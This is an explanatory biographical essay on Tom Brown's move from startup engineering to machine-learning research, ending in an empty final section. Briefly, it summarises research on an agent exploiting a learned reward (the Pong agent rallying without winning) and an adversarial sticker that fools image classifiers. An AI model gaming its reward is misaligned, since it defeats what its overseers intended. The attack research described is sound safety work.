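# Tom Brown's move from software engineering to machine learning research

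## Who Tom Brown is and why he left software engineering

Tom Brown is a co-founder of Anthropic, the artificial intelligence (AI) company that develops the Claude models. The CEOInterviews.AI profile *Tom Brown* gives his title as chief compute officer. He earned a master of engineering degree in computer science and brain and cognitive sciences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to The Org's *Tom Brown*, and worked at several small startups until 2014. He then taught himself machine learning (ML), which is building programs that learn from data instead of following rules a person wrote, and found engineering work at OpenAI, then a new research laboratory. After about a year he left for Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. He returned to OpenAI a year later and led the engineering of the language model GPT-3. He is the first author of the GPT-3 paper,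 which has more than 60,000 citations according to NeuronFeed's *Tom Brown*. In 2021 he and six colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

### Three kinds of job

A software engineer builds and maintains programs that customers or colleagues use. A research engineer builds, runs and debugs a research team's software and experiments. A research scientist chooses the questions, proposes the methods and writes up the findings, and usually has a doctorate. If a laboratory wants to know whether a larger model plays a video game better than a smaller one, the scientist designs the comparison and decides what would count as an answer. The research engineer connects the game to the learning program, spreads the training over many machines and works out why a run failed. If the laboratory later sells access to the model, software engineers build the service that customers use.

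In practice, ML roles overlap. The career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours listed "the fluidity of roles in ML" among the topics of a podcast episode on ML engineering and safety. OpenAI's early hires also came from mixed backgrounds. *Team update*, the OpenAI post that welcomed Brown, described each of fifteen newcomers and mentioned a completed doctorate for two. Most of the others came from engineering jobs at companies such as Facebook, Dropbox and Palantir.

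### Where the story comes from

Nearly everything known about Brown's switch comes from Brown, who has told the story in public at least three times. He wrote the earliest version, *How I made the switch to AI research*, for South Park Commons, a community for people starting over in their careers, which he had joined to study. That copy is undated, but he reposted the essay on his Medium page on 3 August 2017 (Brown, 2017), so he wrote it within about two years of the events. The essay is short and also advertises South Park Commons and its speaker series.

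The longest version is an interview on the Lightcone, a show made by the startup funder Y Combinator. Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025) dates the video to 19 August 2025, and the audio edition, Lightcone Podcast's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), followed two days later. InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder* is a full machine transcript. It garbles names (MIRI, a research institute, comes out as "Merie") and marks changes of speaker without identifying anyone, so readers have to work out from context which remarks are Brown's, but the substance is clear enough. The interview's weakness is that Brown was recalling events ten years old, and he said "I think" before several of the dates and durations.

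The third telling is a conversation with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, placed it at a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 2 September 2026, and reported that Lutnick invited Brown to introduce himself to the ministers because "a little story helps". The news agency IANS quoted the career passages at length, though they are compressed. Brown also emailed career tips to Business Insider in August 2025, but those are advice for other people.

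### The startup years

Brown was 21 when he joined his first startup in the summer of 2009. Two friends had founded it after watching another friend go through Y Combinator, and he became their first employee. The transcript spells the company's name Linked Language, and its users were teachers. He could have gone to a large technology company, and he told the Lightcone hosts that he would probably have learned more software engineering there. But the startup gave him what he called the most valuable shift in mindset he has had. He said that at school he had done the tasks people handed him, like a dog waiting for someone to fill its bowl. At a company that "would die by default", he and his friends had to hunt for their food like wolves.

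After going back to MIT, Brown became the first engineer at MoPub, a mobile advertising company. He has said that he struggled there, and that he wanted to be a wolf but was "really bad at programming". OpenAI later described his work more favorably, crediting him with early versions of MoPub's core server. The job gave him his first experience of scaling up a system.

In the winter of 2012 a college friend persuaded Brown to start a company, Solid Stage, with Y Combinator's backing. It aimed to help programmers deploy and run their software more easily, as a more flexible rival to the hosting service Heroku. Brown said that in practice this meant a more complicated one. The Y Combinator partners did not understand the plan and called the founders back while they were driving home from the interview. The board had an angry face on it, with a question about what they were actually going to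 build. They got the funding anyway. Halfway through the programme Brown still could not say what the product was, or give it a mission he would want to work on for his whole life, and he left.

Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, then introduced Brown to Michael Waxman, who had founded Grouper. Grouper arranged drinks between two groups of three friends, and Brown, who called himself "an incredibly awkward kid", liked the idea of meeting strangers with friends around for safety. OpenAI and The Org both call him Grouper's co-founder and chief technology officer, but in the interview he calls Waxman the founder and says he himself came through an introduction. He ran the engineering interviews, and in the 2017 essay he wrote that he had grown a company to thirty people, presumably Grouper. One of Grouper's keenest users was Greg Brockman, who was then at the payments company Stripe and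 later co-founded OpenAI. He and Brown became close friends, which mattered a good deal to what happened afterwards.

Grouper grew and then stalled, which Brown attributes to the arrival of Tinder. He says Grouper had protected people from rejection by matching them blind, and Tinder did this better by connecting two people only after both had shown interest. Revenue fell, but Brown's main job was still to recruit engineers, which meant selling them on a vision he no longer believed in. He left in June 2014, burned out.

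### The case for AI, and the doubts

In the conversation with Lutnick, Brown traced his interest to a few friends who told him that AI might reach human-level intelligence within their lifetimes, "in the next 50 years". He thought it sounded crazy, but also that it would be the most important event in human history if it happened. He ranked it above the industrial revolution because industrial machines took over work that people did with their bodies. He said bodies are only the second most important thing about humans and "the main thing is our minds."

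Because the stakes are so large, this argument requires only a fair chance of human-level AI within fifty years, not confidence that it is near. But the argument is about what matters, and it gave Brown no reason to think he himself could contribute.

The motive Brown describes now is probably close to the one he had at the time, though he may have read some of it back into the decision since. In his 2017 essay he says only that he "wanted to help with AI research" and gives no reason. He offered the fuller motive in 2025 and 2026, as a founder of a company that explains its own existence in much the same terms. Some older evidence does support him. The Medium copy of the essay recommends a reading list on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, though the South Park Commons copy leaves it out. He also told the Lightcone hosts that when he was planning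 his move he saw three places to apply: DeepMind, Google Brain and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI was a small nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, an odd choice for somebody who simply wanted to join a growing industry.

His doubts were mostly about his ability. He had got a B minus in linear algebra, which most machine learning relies on, though later in the same interview he said it might have been a C plus. He thought only a "top superstar" could be useful in AI research. He already knew how to do startups, and founding another one was the obvious alternative to retraining.

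In the interview, Brown recalled that his friends thought his plan to go into research was "weird and bad", considered AI safety about as pressing as overpopulation on Mars, and were unsure he would be any good at the work. Presumably these were not the friends who had brought him the idea, unless those friends had become less keen on it. He says he went back and forth for about six months while trying to build up the courage, and did not try very hard in that time.

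In the essay, Brown described the fear differently. He worried about throwing away years of work, and he praised South Park Commons as a place where he could take off his "armor of expertise" and be a novice again. At about 26, with a company behind him, he had a professional standing to lose, apart from any doubts about his mathematical talent. By his account, the fear lifted quickly, and things became "vastly easier" once he had committed himself.

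### How long the switch took

Brown told the Lightcone hosts that he left Grouper in June 2014 and joined OpenAI, he thought, "a year later". The gap must have been at least about eighteen months, because he also said in the interview that he wrote to Brockman as soon as OpenAI was announced. The announcement came in December 2015; MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015), a post welcoming the new laboratory, is dated 11 December.

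OpenAI's own staff announcements suggest a still later date. OpenAI did not mention Brown among the new arrivals in its August 2016 update, which is dated the 16th in Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, a list of the laboratory's posts on the forum Hacker News. The update that welcomes him refers to Universe, OpenAI software that reached Hacker News on 5 December 2016, so that update most likely appeared in December or early in 2017.

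| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Brown leaves Grouper | His memory in 2025 (InfoCaptor) |
| Summer 2014 | Three months of rest, spent partly on building an art car | His memory in 2025 (InfoCaptor) |
| 2014 or 2015 | He begins to study AI | 2014 in the talk with Lutnick (IANS), 2015 in the essay (Brown) |
| December 2015 | OpenAI goes public and Brown writes to Brockman | The date is documented (MIRI); the message is his memory |
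| 16 August 2016 | OpenAI lists new staff without Brown | Documents (OpenAI, Plushcap) |
| About December 2016 or later | OpenAI welcomes Brown among staff who joined since its last update | Document (OpenAI), dated by its mention of Universe |
| 9 June 2017 | Brown writes that he has spent "the last year" on reinforcement learning | Document (Brown) |

The last entry seems to conflict with the update that leaves Brown out. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions, often in a game, and Brown's first task at OpenAI was to connect the game StarCraft to such programs. If "the last year" is roughly accurate, he was doing this work by the middle of 2016, a little before the update. He may have begun informally, or OpenAI may have been slow to list him. A start between the middle and the end of 2016 fits all the documents fairly well and makes the gap after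 Grouper two years or slightly more.

Brown describes three months of rest, about six months of wavering, a three-month contract at the streaming company Twitch to build up savings he could live on without a wage, and six months of study. These periods add up to about eighteen months, or less if they overlapped, which is short of two years. He probably spent the missing time wavering. If so, he drifted through much of 2015, took the contract late that year, and did most of his studying in the first half of 2016, when Brockman already knew he was interested. No document confirms this reconstruction, but it would reconcile the six months in the essay, which end with "a position at OpenAI", with the laboratory's own records. It also matters to anyone who uses his timetable as a guide, because the six months of study were perhaps a quarter of the time between his last startup and his new job.

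His accounts of how long he studied are easier to reconcile, since he studied for six months in both. In the essay, he "blocked off three months" to see whether he could make progress, and had the job after six months of focused work. In the interview, he says he judged from the start that he would need six.

Two other numbers look rounded up. According to the essay, Brown spent eight years on web startups before 2015. But his first startup job began in the summer of 2009 and his last ended in June 2014, a span of five years that included a return to university. Eight years is the time between 2009 and the essay's publication in 2017. Brown also told Lutnick's audience that he was one of OpenAI's first 20 employees. In the update that welcomed him, OpenAI gave its headcount as 45 and named 22 people as new since the previous update, so 23 were already there. Unless the 45 included temporary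 staff, Brown was the 24th employee at the earliest, which is closer to the "couple dozen" that one of the Lightcone hosts suggested.

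## How he taught himself machine learning

### Paying for the time

By the end of his summer off, Brown had run out of money. The three-month contract at Twitch earned him enough to live on for another six months. He planned to use that time to learn enough that he "would not be a drag" on a laboratory, as he puts it in InfoCaptor's transcript. If he started with no savings, he must have saved about two thirds of his take-home pay, since three months' pay had to cover nine months of living costs.

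Brown studied between jobs. He has not said how many hours a week he put in, but six months at forty hours a week would come to a little over 1,000 hours. Someone studying ten hours a week alongside a job would need two years to match that.

### The plan

Brown recalled in 2025 that his plan consisted of a machine learning course on Coursera, some Kaggle projects, the textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*, and a book on statistics. In his 2017 essay, he also mentioned a Stanford course, CS231n.

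Brown did not name the course he took on Coursera, a website that hosts university courses. The best known at the time was Andrew Ng's, which starts with fitting a straight line to data and works up to small neural networks. A course like this teaches the basic loop of machine learning, in which a program makes a prediction, a formula measures its error, and a rule adjusts the program's numbers to make the next prediction a little better.

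On Kaggle, organisations post a dataset and a prediction problem, and entrants compete for the best score. Entrants see the answers for part of the data and have to predict the rest. This teaches skills that lectures tend to skip, such as cleaning up messy data. Entrants also score poorly if their program overfits, meaning it memorises its training examples and then does badly on new ones.

*Linear Algebra Done Right*, by Sheldon Axler, is a book of proofs about vector spaces and the maps between them, usually for students taking the subject a second time. It has little of the numerical calculation that ML programs constantly perform. It makes more sense for Brown, who took his college grade as a sign that he had never understood the subject, than for an engineer in a hurry.

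Statistics helps researchers judge experiments. Suppose one model labels 81% of 1,000 test images correctly and another labels 80%. Each score could easily be a point higher or lower with a different 1,000 images, so the test gives little reason to prefer the first model.

Brown also needed a GPU, a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel, because neural networks train very slowly without one. He said he "bought" one with credits he had as a Y Combinator alumnus and logged in to it from his own computer to work through his courses. Startup credits usually pay for cloud computing, so he may have rented it. He already knew how to work on a remote machine through a text window.

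CS231n comes first among the resources in the essay. It covers convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect a pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. *Distilled Notes for Stanford CS231n* (Chadha, 2020) reproduces a course description in which the teachers promise "practical engineering tricks for training and fine-tuning the networks" as well as the algorithms. The course was probably closer to a research engineer's daily work than anything else on Brown's list.

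Brown said he mostly practised on image classification, because that was what all the courses taught. The reason goes back to 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Programs in the contest sort photographs into a thousand categories. *Lecture 5* of CS231n (Li, Karpathy and Johnson, 2016), given on 20 January 2016, about when Brown was probably studying, lists AlexNet as one of deep learning's "first strong results", alongside a 2010 paper on speech recognition. Images also suited beginners, because large sets of labelled pictures were free to download, every answer was plainly right or wrong, and a student could train a respectable network on a single GPU.

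### A worked example

CS231n starts with a linear classifier, which is much simpler than a convolutional network and whose arithmetic shows how the mathematics is used. The task is to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue. According to Stanford's *Lecture 2* (2025), from a later year of the course, the classifier takes in 3,072 numbers and produces ten, one score for each class.

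To get the score for "cat", the program multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by its own weight, adds up the results, and then adds one more number, the bias. The other nine classes have their own weights and biases. *[CS231] Linear Classifier* (2017), a blogger's copy of the course notes, writes the whole calculation as

f(x) = Wx + b

where x is the image, W is a table of 10 × 3,072 weights and b is a column of 10 biases. The classifier therefore has 30,720 + 10 = 30,730 numbers to learn. Linear algebra is the mathematics of such tables, and without it a student could not read this line or predict the size of what comes out.

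The next step turns scores into probabilities. The program raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of all ten, which gives ten positive numbers that add up to 1. This operation is the softmax. The loss, the measure of error, is then

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct class)

It is zero if the program gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it rises as that probability falls.

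Before training, the weights are close to zero, so all ten scores are too, and every class gets a probability of about one tenth. The loss should therefore start at about −ln(0.1), or 2.303.

Training uses calculus to lower the loss. For each score, the slope of the loss is the probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. At the start this gives −0.9 for the correct class and +0.1 for each of the others, so the program raises the correct score and lowers the other nine. To do this, it changes each weight in proportion to the slope and to the pixel value that the weight multiplies, and it repeats the process over thousands of images. A deep network does the same through many layers, using backpropagation to work out the slopes. None of this goes beyond the first year or two of a university mathematics course, which suggests that Brown's grade was less of an obstacle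 than he feared.

Knowing the starting loss also helps in finding mistakes. *Softmax exercise*, a completed copy of a CS231n homework, prints a first loss of 2.387537 beside the expected 2.302585 and includes a question about why the two should be close. They differ slightly because the starting weights are small random numbers, not zeros, so thousands of small products add up to slightly unequal scores.

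If a student accidentally leaves the correct class out of the softmax total, the program still runs and training still lowers the loss. But with equal scores the first loss is now ln 9, or 2.197, and a student who has calculated the expected value will know that something is wrong. The error is only about 0.1, hardly more than the harmless difference in the homework, so a careful student would set all the weights to exactly zero and run the check again. A correct program then matches ln 10, about 2.303, to every digit printed.

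The check does not detect wrong labels. If half the photographs are mislabeled, the first loss is still 2.303, because the model initially assigns every label a probability of one tenth.

### Slow feedback and silent errors

In *How I became a machine learning practitioner*, published on 30 July 2019, Brockman described finding small bugs that had been corrupting his results all along. Brown replied on Twitter the same day that learning the work was "a long slog even for legendary hackers". He said this was because ML engineers wait minutes or days to see the result of a change, while ordinary programmers wait seconds, and because ML errors are often silent.

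In machine learning, slow feedback and unclear errors make each other worse. A web programmer who breaks something usually sees an error message or a blank page and fixes it within a few hours. An ML engineer may wait a day for a run to finish, get a slightly disappointing result, and not know whether the idea or the code was at fault.

Andrej Karpathy, one of the teachers of CS231n, had made the same complaint that April in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*. In one of his examples, a programmer flips training pictures left to right to add variety but forgets to flip the labels that depend on direction. The network may still work fairly well, because it can learn to detect flipped pictures and reverse its answers for them. In another, a counting error gives a model the item it is supposed to predict as input. Enam, in an essay on why machine learning is hard, described a loss that fell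 steadily but kept jumping back up because his program had not shuffled the training data properly.

Brown wrote in the same thread that most people in the field deal with this by using a "ratchet". They start from a model that is known to work, record its loss curve on a small task that trains in about a minute, make one tiny change, and check the curve again. They do a full training run only after about five such changes. If the curve gets worse, the last change is almost certainly the cause.

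The first shortcut he added was to check, before anything else, that the model can memorise a single small batch of examples and quickly bring its loss to zero. A model that cannot do this is broken. This complements the check on the starting loss by testing whether the program learns at all, but it will not catch wrong labels either, because a model can memorise those too.

Another was to have the program check the dimensions of its tables of numbers and stop if they are wrong. ML software often stretches tables of different shapes to fit each other. If a programmer subtracts a column of 100 predictions from a row of 100 correct answers, the software may compare every prediction with every answer and return 10,000 differences. Their average looks like a reasonable loss. With a one-line check, the program crashes instead, which is much easier to deal with.

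Correct code can be hard to judge because its results can vary between runs. In a note from June 2017, Brown ran the same small calculation four times on a CPU and got 23.066511 every time. On a GPU the last digits varied, because the chip adds numbers in whatever order they become ready, which changes the rounding. He wrote that forcing identical results would make his code ten times slower. Such differences can grow over a long training run, so for image classification he gave up on exact repetition and compared several runs of each algorithm.

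Brown probably learned most of this on the job. He wrote the note and the thread after joining OpenAI, and faults are easier to find in coursework, where students can check their results. The softmax homework prints the expected answer next to the student's own, and Kaggle gives entrants a score they can compare with everyone else's. In research, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Six months of courses could teach Brown what a loss is and roughly where it should start, but could give him only a little practice at finding faults without an answer to check against.

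### South Park Commons

Brown had company during those six months, so "self-taught" is slightly misleading. A friend introduced him to Ruchi Sanghvi, an early Facebook engineer who had founded South Park Commons. When Brown wrote his essay, its members included the maintainer of a popular open-source project who was learning to sell to businesses, and an infrastructure engineer who was starting a fund for nuclear fusion companies.

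Several members wanted to learn about AI, so they worked through a curriculum of courses together and set up a group to read research papers. The reading group may have been more useful than the courses for someone coming from web startups. Courses start from the beginning, but researchers write papers for readers who already know the notation and earlier work, and a beginner working alone can spend a day trying to understand one undefined symbol.

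The other benefit was the freedom to be a novice, which Brown had praised in the essay. Being a beginner was presumably less embarrassing among people who were all beginners at something. Brockman wrote that his own biggest obstacle had been "getting ok with being a beginner again", even though he was already at OpenAI at the time.

How much difference South Park Commons made is hard to judge. Brown's essay was partly an advertisement for the group, and on the Lightcone he described the six months without mentioning it. The essay is at least specific, and he wrote it much closer to the events. The group was also brand new when he joined, and has since become selective. According to South Park Commons' *Great ideas rarely emerge from isolation*, members now apply, interview and stay for a six-month residency, and most want to start companies.

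### What the plan left out

Brown's plan did not cover training across many machines, which became his speciality. He had one GPU, and his knowledge of running large systems came from his startup jobs. The plan did not cover language models either, but Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, until 2017. The more immediate gap was reinforcement learning, which took up his first year at OpenAI. None of the courses and books he named was mainly about it, though the extra study that Pieter Abbeel, an adviser to OpenAI, helped him plan may have covered some of it.

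Brown's plan surprisingly omitted safety research, despite his interest in MIRI. The safety reading list he later recommended, Leike's *AI safety syllabus* (2016), is very unlikely to have shaped the plan, because it dates from August 2016, when Brown had probably finished or nearly finished his six months. He may have decided to become employable first, and there was little safety research to study yet. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on Leike's list that connects safety to ordinary ML research, came out only in June 2016.

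Brown's plan was narrower than Leike's syllabus, which Leike wrote for undergraduates choosing their courses and for people moving in from other fields. Leike recommended a dozen textbooks across six main technical subjects, including reinforcement learning and game theory, while Brown mentioned two books. Brown was preparing to be useful to researchers as an engineer, so he could skip most of what a future researcher would have to read.

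Before listing the plan on the Lightcone, Brown said he did not think it was "the right plan now", and he presented it as what such a plan looked like in 2015.

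## How he got into OpenAI and became a researcher

### The message to Brockman

Brown's friendship with Greg Brockman grew out of Grouper. He told the Lightcone hosts that only Brockman went on more Grouper evenings than he did, and that for about a year Brockman asked every week in Stripe's office chat which colleagues were coming along.

According to InfoCaptor's transcript, Brown messaged Brockman after OpenAI's announcement and admitted that he had gotten a B minus in linear algebra. He said he knew some engineering, had done a bit of work on distributed systems (software that runs one job across many computers), and would happily "mop floors" if that was what OpenAI needed. Brockman replied that few people knew both machine learning and distributed systems, so Brown should go ahead.

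Brockman also introduced Brown to Pieter Abbeel, who helped him put together a small course of study. Brown then checked in about once a month, presumably with Brockman. After a couple of months he heard that OpenAI wanted its programs to play games and needed somebody to build a StarCraft environment. He took the job, which was a specific software project and not a research post.

### What a game environment is

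A program that learns by reinforcement needs something to act on. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the usual arrangement. At each step the agent, which is the program that learns, receives an observation and sends back an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a number. The agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

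where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that early rewards count for more than late ones. In StarCraft, a strategy game about building bases and armies, the observation might be the positions of all visible units, the action an order to one of them, and the reward 1 for winning the game and 0 for everything else.

An image classifier can learn from a fixed set of labelled photographs, but a game-playing agent needs a running game, because its next observation depends on the action it has just taken. Someone has to write software that sends the agent observations, carries out its actions, calculates rewards and restarts the game when it ends. Commercial games are made for people using a screen and a mouse, and few include such software.

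Brockman did similar work for Dota 2, another strategy game, and described it on Y Combinator's podcast. His team had rejected the more popular League of Legends because it did not run on Linux and had no interface for other programs to control it. Dota 2 had both, but its files came to 17 gigabytes and OpenAI's storage system accepted pieces of at most five, so he wrote a tool to split them. He then wrote software that sent every change in the game to a Python program and returned the program's commands to the game. After that, his colleagues could start a game with a line of code and mostly ignore the underlying software.

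The environment also has to be fast. Christiano and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. One copy of a game running at normal speed takes about six weeks to produce 1,000 hours, while a hundred copies on separate machines take ten hours. Keeping a hundred copies running is a distributed systems problem, which an engineer can solve without knowing how the agent learns.

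Brown's claim that he did basically no machine learning in his first nine months at OpenAI is quite believable. Szymon Sidor, a research scientist on the Dota 2 team, said on the same podcast that the machine learning side had taken perhaps a few person-weeks, far less than the engineering. One of his colleagues had spent three months writing a bot by hand. Once the environment worked, the team needed only a week or two to train a bot that beat it.

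### What got him the job

Brown has given different accounts of what mattered. In his 2017 essay, he credited South Park Commons and six months of focused work. He mentioned Brockman only as the writer of a useful Quora post on learning deep learning, and nothing in the essay suggests that the two were friends. In the Lightcone version, Brockman answers the message, finds him a tutor and stays in touch until a suitable project comes up, which makes the friendship look much more important.

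The friendship would not have helped much if Brown had not had engineering skills that OpenAI needed. In 2019 Brockman said that 25% of the team mainly used software skills, 25% mainly used machine learning skills and 50% used a mix of the two. He also said on the podcast that a solid engineer with no experience of AI could be productive "from day one". Brockman was recruiting, so he had a reason to be encouraging, but Brown's nine months of work on the environment support his claim.

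This makes the six months of study seem less decisive than the essay suggests, since Brown did not need them for the work he was first hired to do. They may still have helped him get hired, because Brockman had asked for people who knew both fields and could see from the check-ins that Brown was serious. The study probably helped him most after he joined. In *It's time to become an ML engineer*, Brockman wrote that engineers with no background in the subject can contribute immediately but have more impact as they learn more of it. He also wrote that engineers entering the field succeed only about half the time. Brown's engineering skills and his friend were probably enough to get him hired, but without the study he might have stayed an infrastructure engineer.

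### Human preferences and adversarial examples

Brown was third author on the June 2017 human preferences paper. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody can write a good reward, such as scrambling an egg. An agent trained on a crude reward can score well without doing what people wanted, and they connected this to wider worries about AI systems whose objectives differ from human values.

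Their solution was to learn the reward from people. A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, gives each clip a total score, and the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P = e^(score 1) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2))

This is the softmax from Brown's coursework with two options instead of ten. If the scores are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person picks the higher-scoring option is about 73%. Training adjusts the predictor to fit the choices people made, while the agent learns to earn the predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. They had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid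 losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies.

The paper doesn't list who did what. Its method runs three processes at once, for the agent, the collection of human choices and the predictor, and Brown may well have worked on that software. The paper's date is also hard to reconcile with his nine months. If he started in the early summer of 2016, he had about three months after them for machine learning before the paper came out, and if he started in the autumn he had none. He may have rounded the figure up, or he may not count software for an experiment as machine learning. He gave a private email address and no employer, perhaps because he was already moving from OpenAI to Google Brain.

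At Google he became a first author with *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), which describes a printed sticker that fools image classifiers. Brown and his colleagues adjusted the sticker's colours, not the network's weights, to make the answer "toaster" more likely. They averaged over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles so that the sticker would work almost anywhere. One classifier identified a banana on a table with 97% confidence, but when the sticker was placed beside the banana, it identified a toaster with 99% confidence. The sticker worked less well on a phone app it had not been designed for, where it had to fill much of the picture.

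The following September, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Its stated purpose was to test the safety of machine learning systems. Defenders would submit a program that sorts pictures into birds and bicycles and may abstain when unsure. Attackers would look for any picture that people unanimously recognise but the program confidently gets wrong. One such mistake would break a defence, and the first defence to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool. To stop defenders abstaining on everything, the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. Brown was the paper's contact author.

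These two papers are the clearest evidence that Brown became a researcher in the usual sense. He was choosing questions and proposing methods about two years after he studied image classification through online courses. Both papers fit the interest in safety that had drawn him to the field. When he went back to OpenAI, he returned mostly to engineering.

### The scaling laws

Brown dates the work leading up to GPT-3 to 2018 and 2019. In that period his colleagues were measuring how a language model improves as it grows. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss is again −ln of the probability it gave to the right answer, averaged over a text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when data and computing power are plentiful the loss follows

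L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is roughly the number of weights in the model and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. These are small gains, but they kept coming at the same rate across the whole range tested. On a chart with logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line.

Brown told the Lightcone hosts that he had never seen anything hold over 12 orders of magnitude, and that the line persuaded him to move all his work into scaling, which he had not worked on before. His figure is too high, since Kaplan and colleagues reported eight orders of magnitude for computing power and six for model size, and GPT-3 later extended the trend by about two more. A straight line over eight orders of magnitude is still extraordinary, and his reason for changing course does not depend on the exact number.

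Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Brown was one of four people who developed the optimised version of the transformer used in it.

Brown was also impressed by a result he attributes to his colleague Danny Hernandez. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) compared image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and found that training one to the level of AlexNet took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. Brown saw that such efficiency gains multiply the effect of increased spending on computing. If a laboratory spends ten times as much on computing and its methods become 44 times more efficient, the effect is the same as using 440 times the computing with the old methods.

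Brown recalls some researchers complaining that this programme was inelegant brute force. He has said he thinks Anthropic's slogan is "do the stupid thing that works."

### Why GPT-3 needed an engineer

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a laboratory with ten times as much computing power should train a model about five times larger on less than twice as much data. GPT-3 followed this advice, which researchers at DeepMind revised in 2022 in favour of more data. The model has 175 billion weights, or parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2.

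At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 350 gigabytes. A large GPU of the time had 32 gigabytes of memory, so storing the model took eleven of them. Training needs far more memory. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counted 16 bytes per parameter for the standard method, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses that figure.

| Stored for every parameter | Bytes | Total for GPT-3 |
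|---|---|---|
| The weight | 2 | 350 GB |
| Its gradient, the slope of the loss | 2 | 350 GB |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 | 700 GB |
| A running average of the gradient | 4 | 700 GB |
| A running measure of how much the gradient varies | 4 | 700 GB |
| All of these | 16 | 2,800 GB |

The total of 2.8 terabytes fills 88 GPUs. It excludes activations, the intermediate results kept for computing the gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated these at around 60 gigabytes for a model of 100 billion parameters, even with a memory-saving technique. GPT-3's actual total may have been lower, because one of Brown's colleagues developed a way to train entirely with 2-byte numbers. Storing four such numbers per parameter would still have filled 44 GPUs.

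Training GPT-3 took a lot of computation as well as memory. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, puts the training at 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Rajbhandari and colleagues achieved about 38 trillion operations a second per GPU on models of 100 billion parameters. At that speed, one GPU would have needed about 260 years to train GPT-3, and 88 GPUs would have needed about three years. Training it within a month would have required more than 3,000 GPUs.

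The GPUs also have to share the work without spending most of their time waiting for each other. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so one group of GPUs can hold the first few layers and pass its results to the next group. A single table of weights within a layer can have 12,288 × 49,152 entries, about 600 million, so the GPUs in a group can also split each table, calculate their own parts of Wx and exchange the results. Brown and colleagues split the model both ways, choosing the layout to reduce traffic between machines. A bad layout can waste most of the GPUs' capacity. When Rajbhandari and colleagues spread a model of 40 billion parameters over two machines with an existing method, each GPU managed about 5 trillion operations a second, less than 5% of its peak.

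Mistakes are also expensive. A bug in the program meant to remove test questions from GPT-3's training data left some in. Brown and his colleagues could not afford to retrain the model, so they measured how the leftover questions affected its score on each test.

According to the list of contributions in the GPT-3 paper, Brown and six others built the large-scale models, the training infrastructure and the methods for splitting the work. He ran the pre-training experiments with three colleagues, worked on the software for testing the model and helped to write the paper. Dario Amodei "designed and led the research", Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and Alec Radford first showed that language models can pick up a task from a few examples. Brown shares first authorship equally with three of his 30 co-authors. One of the Lightcone hosts called him "the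 one engineer" behind OpenAI's move from TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to GPUs, which is hard to reconcile with the seven people the paper credits for the infrastructure. Brown said the team moved because PyTorch on GPUs was better than TensorFlow on TPUs and let them try things faster.

### From scaling to Anthropic

According to IANS, Brown told Lutnick's audience that the 2019 scaling laws results cut the estimate for human-level AI from 50 years to "on the order of under 10 years" and led to the founding of Anthropic.

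That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. Kaplan and colleagues predicted a model's loss on text, and they noted that the trend must flatten eventually. Their formula doesn't show what loss corresponds to human-level intelligence. GPT-3 made the conclusion more reasonable, because models with lower loss did better on a wide range of tasks, including some that its makers had designed to be unlike anything in the training data.

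For Brown, a shorter timeline made safety more urgent. OpenAI's safety and scaling groups both reported to Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, and Brown says the people in them took the scaling laws more seriously than anyone else. They expected humanity to hand over control to AI eventually, and were not sure that the AI would share human aims by then. They wanted an institution that could "handle the weight of that". This group became the core of Anthropic. People disagree about whether worrying about powerful AI is a good reason to found a company that builds it, and Brown says it was not at all clear to him at the time that leaving OpenAI was right for the world.

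His own work hardly changed. In Anthropic's first year, his two main projects were building the infrastructure to train a model and getting the computing power to run it.

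## How the story is used as career advice, and who can copy it

### Who tells the story, and why

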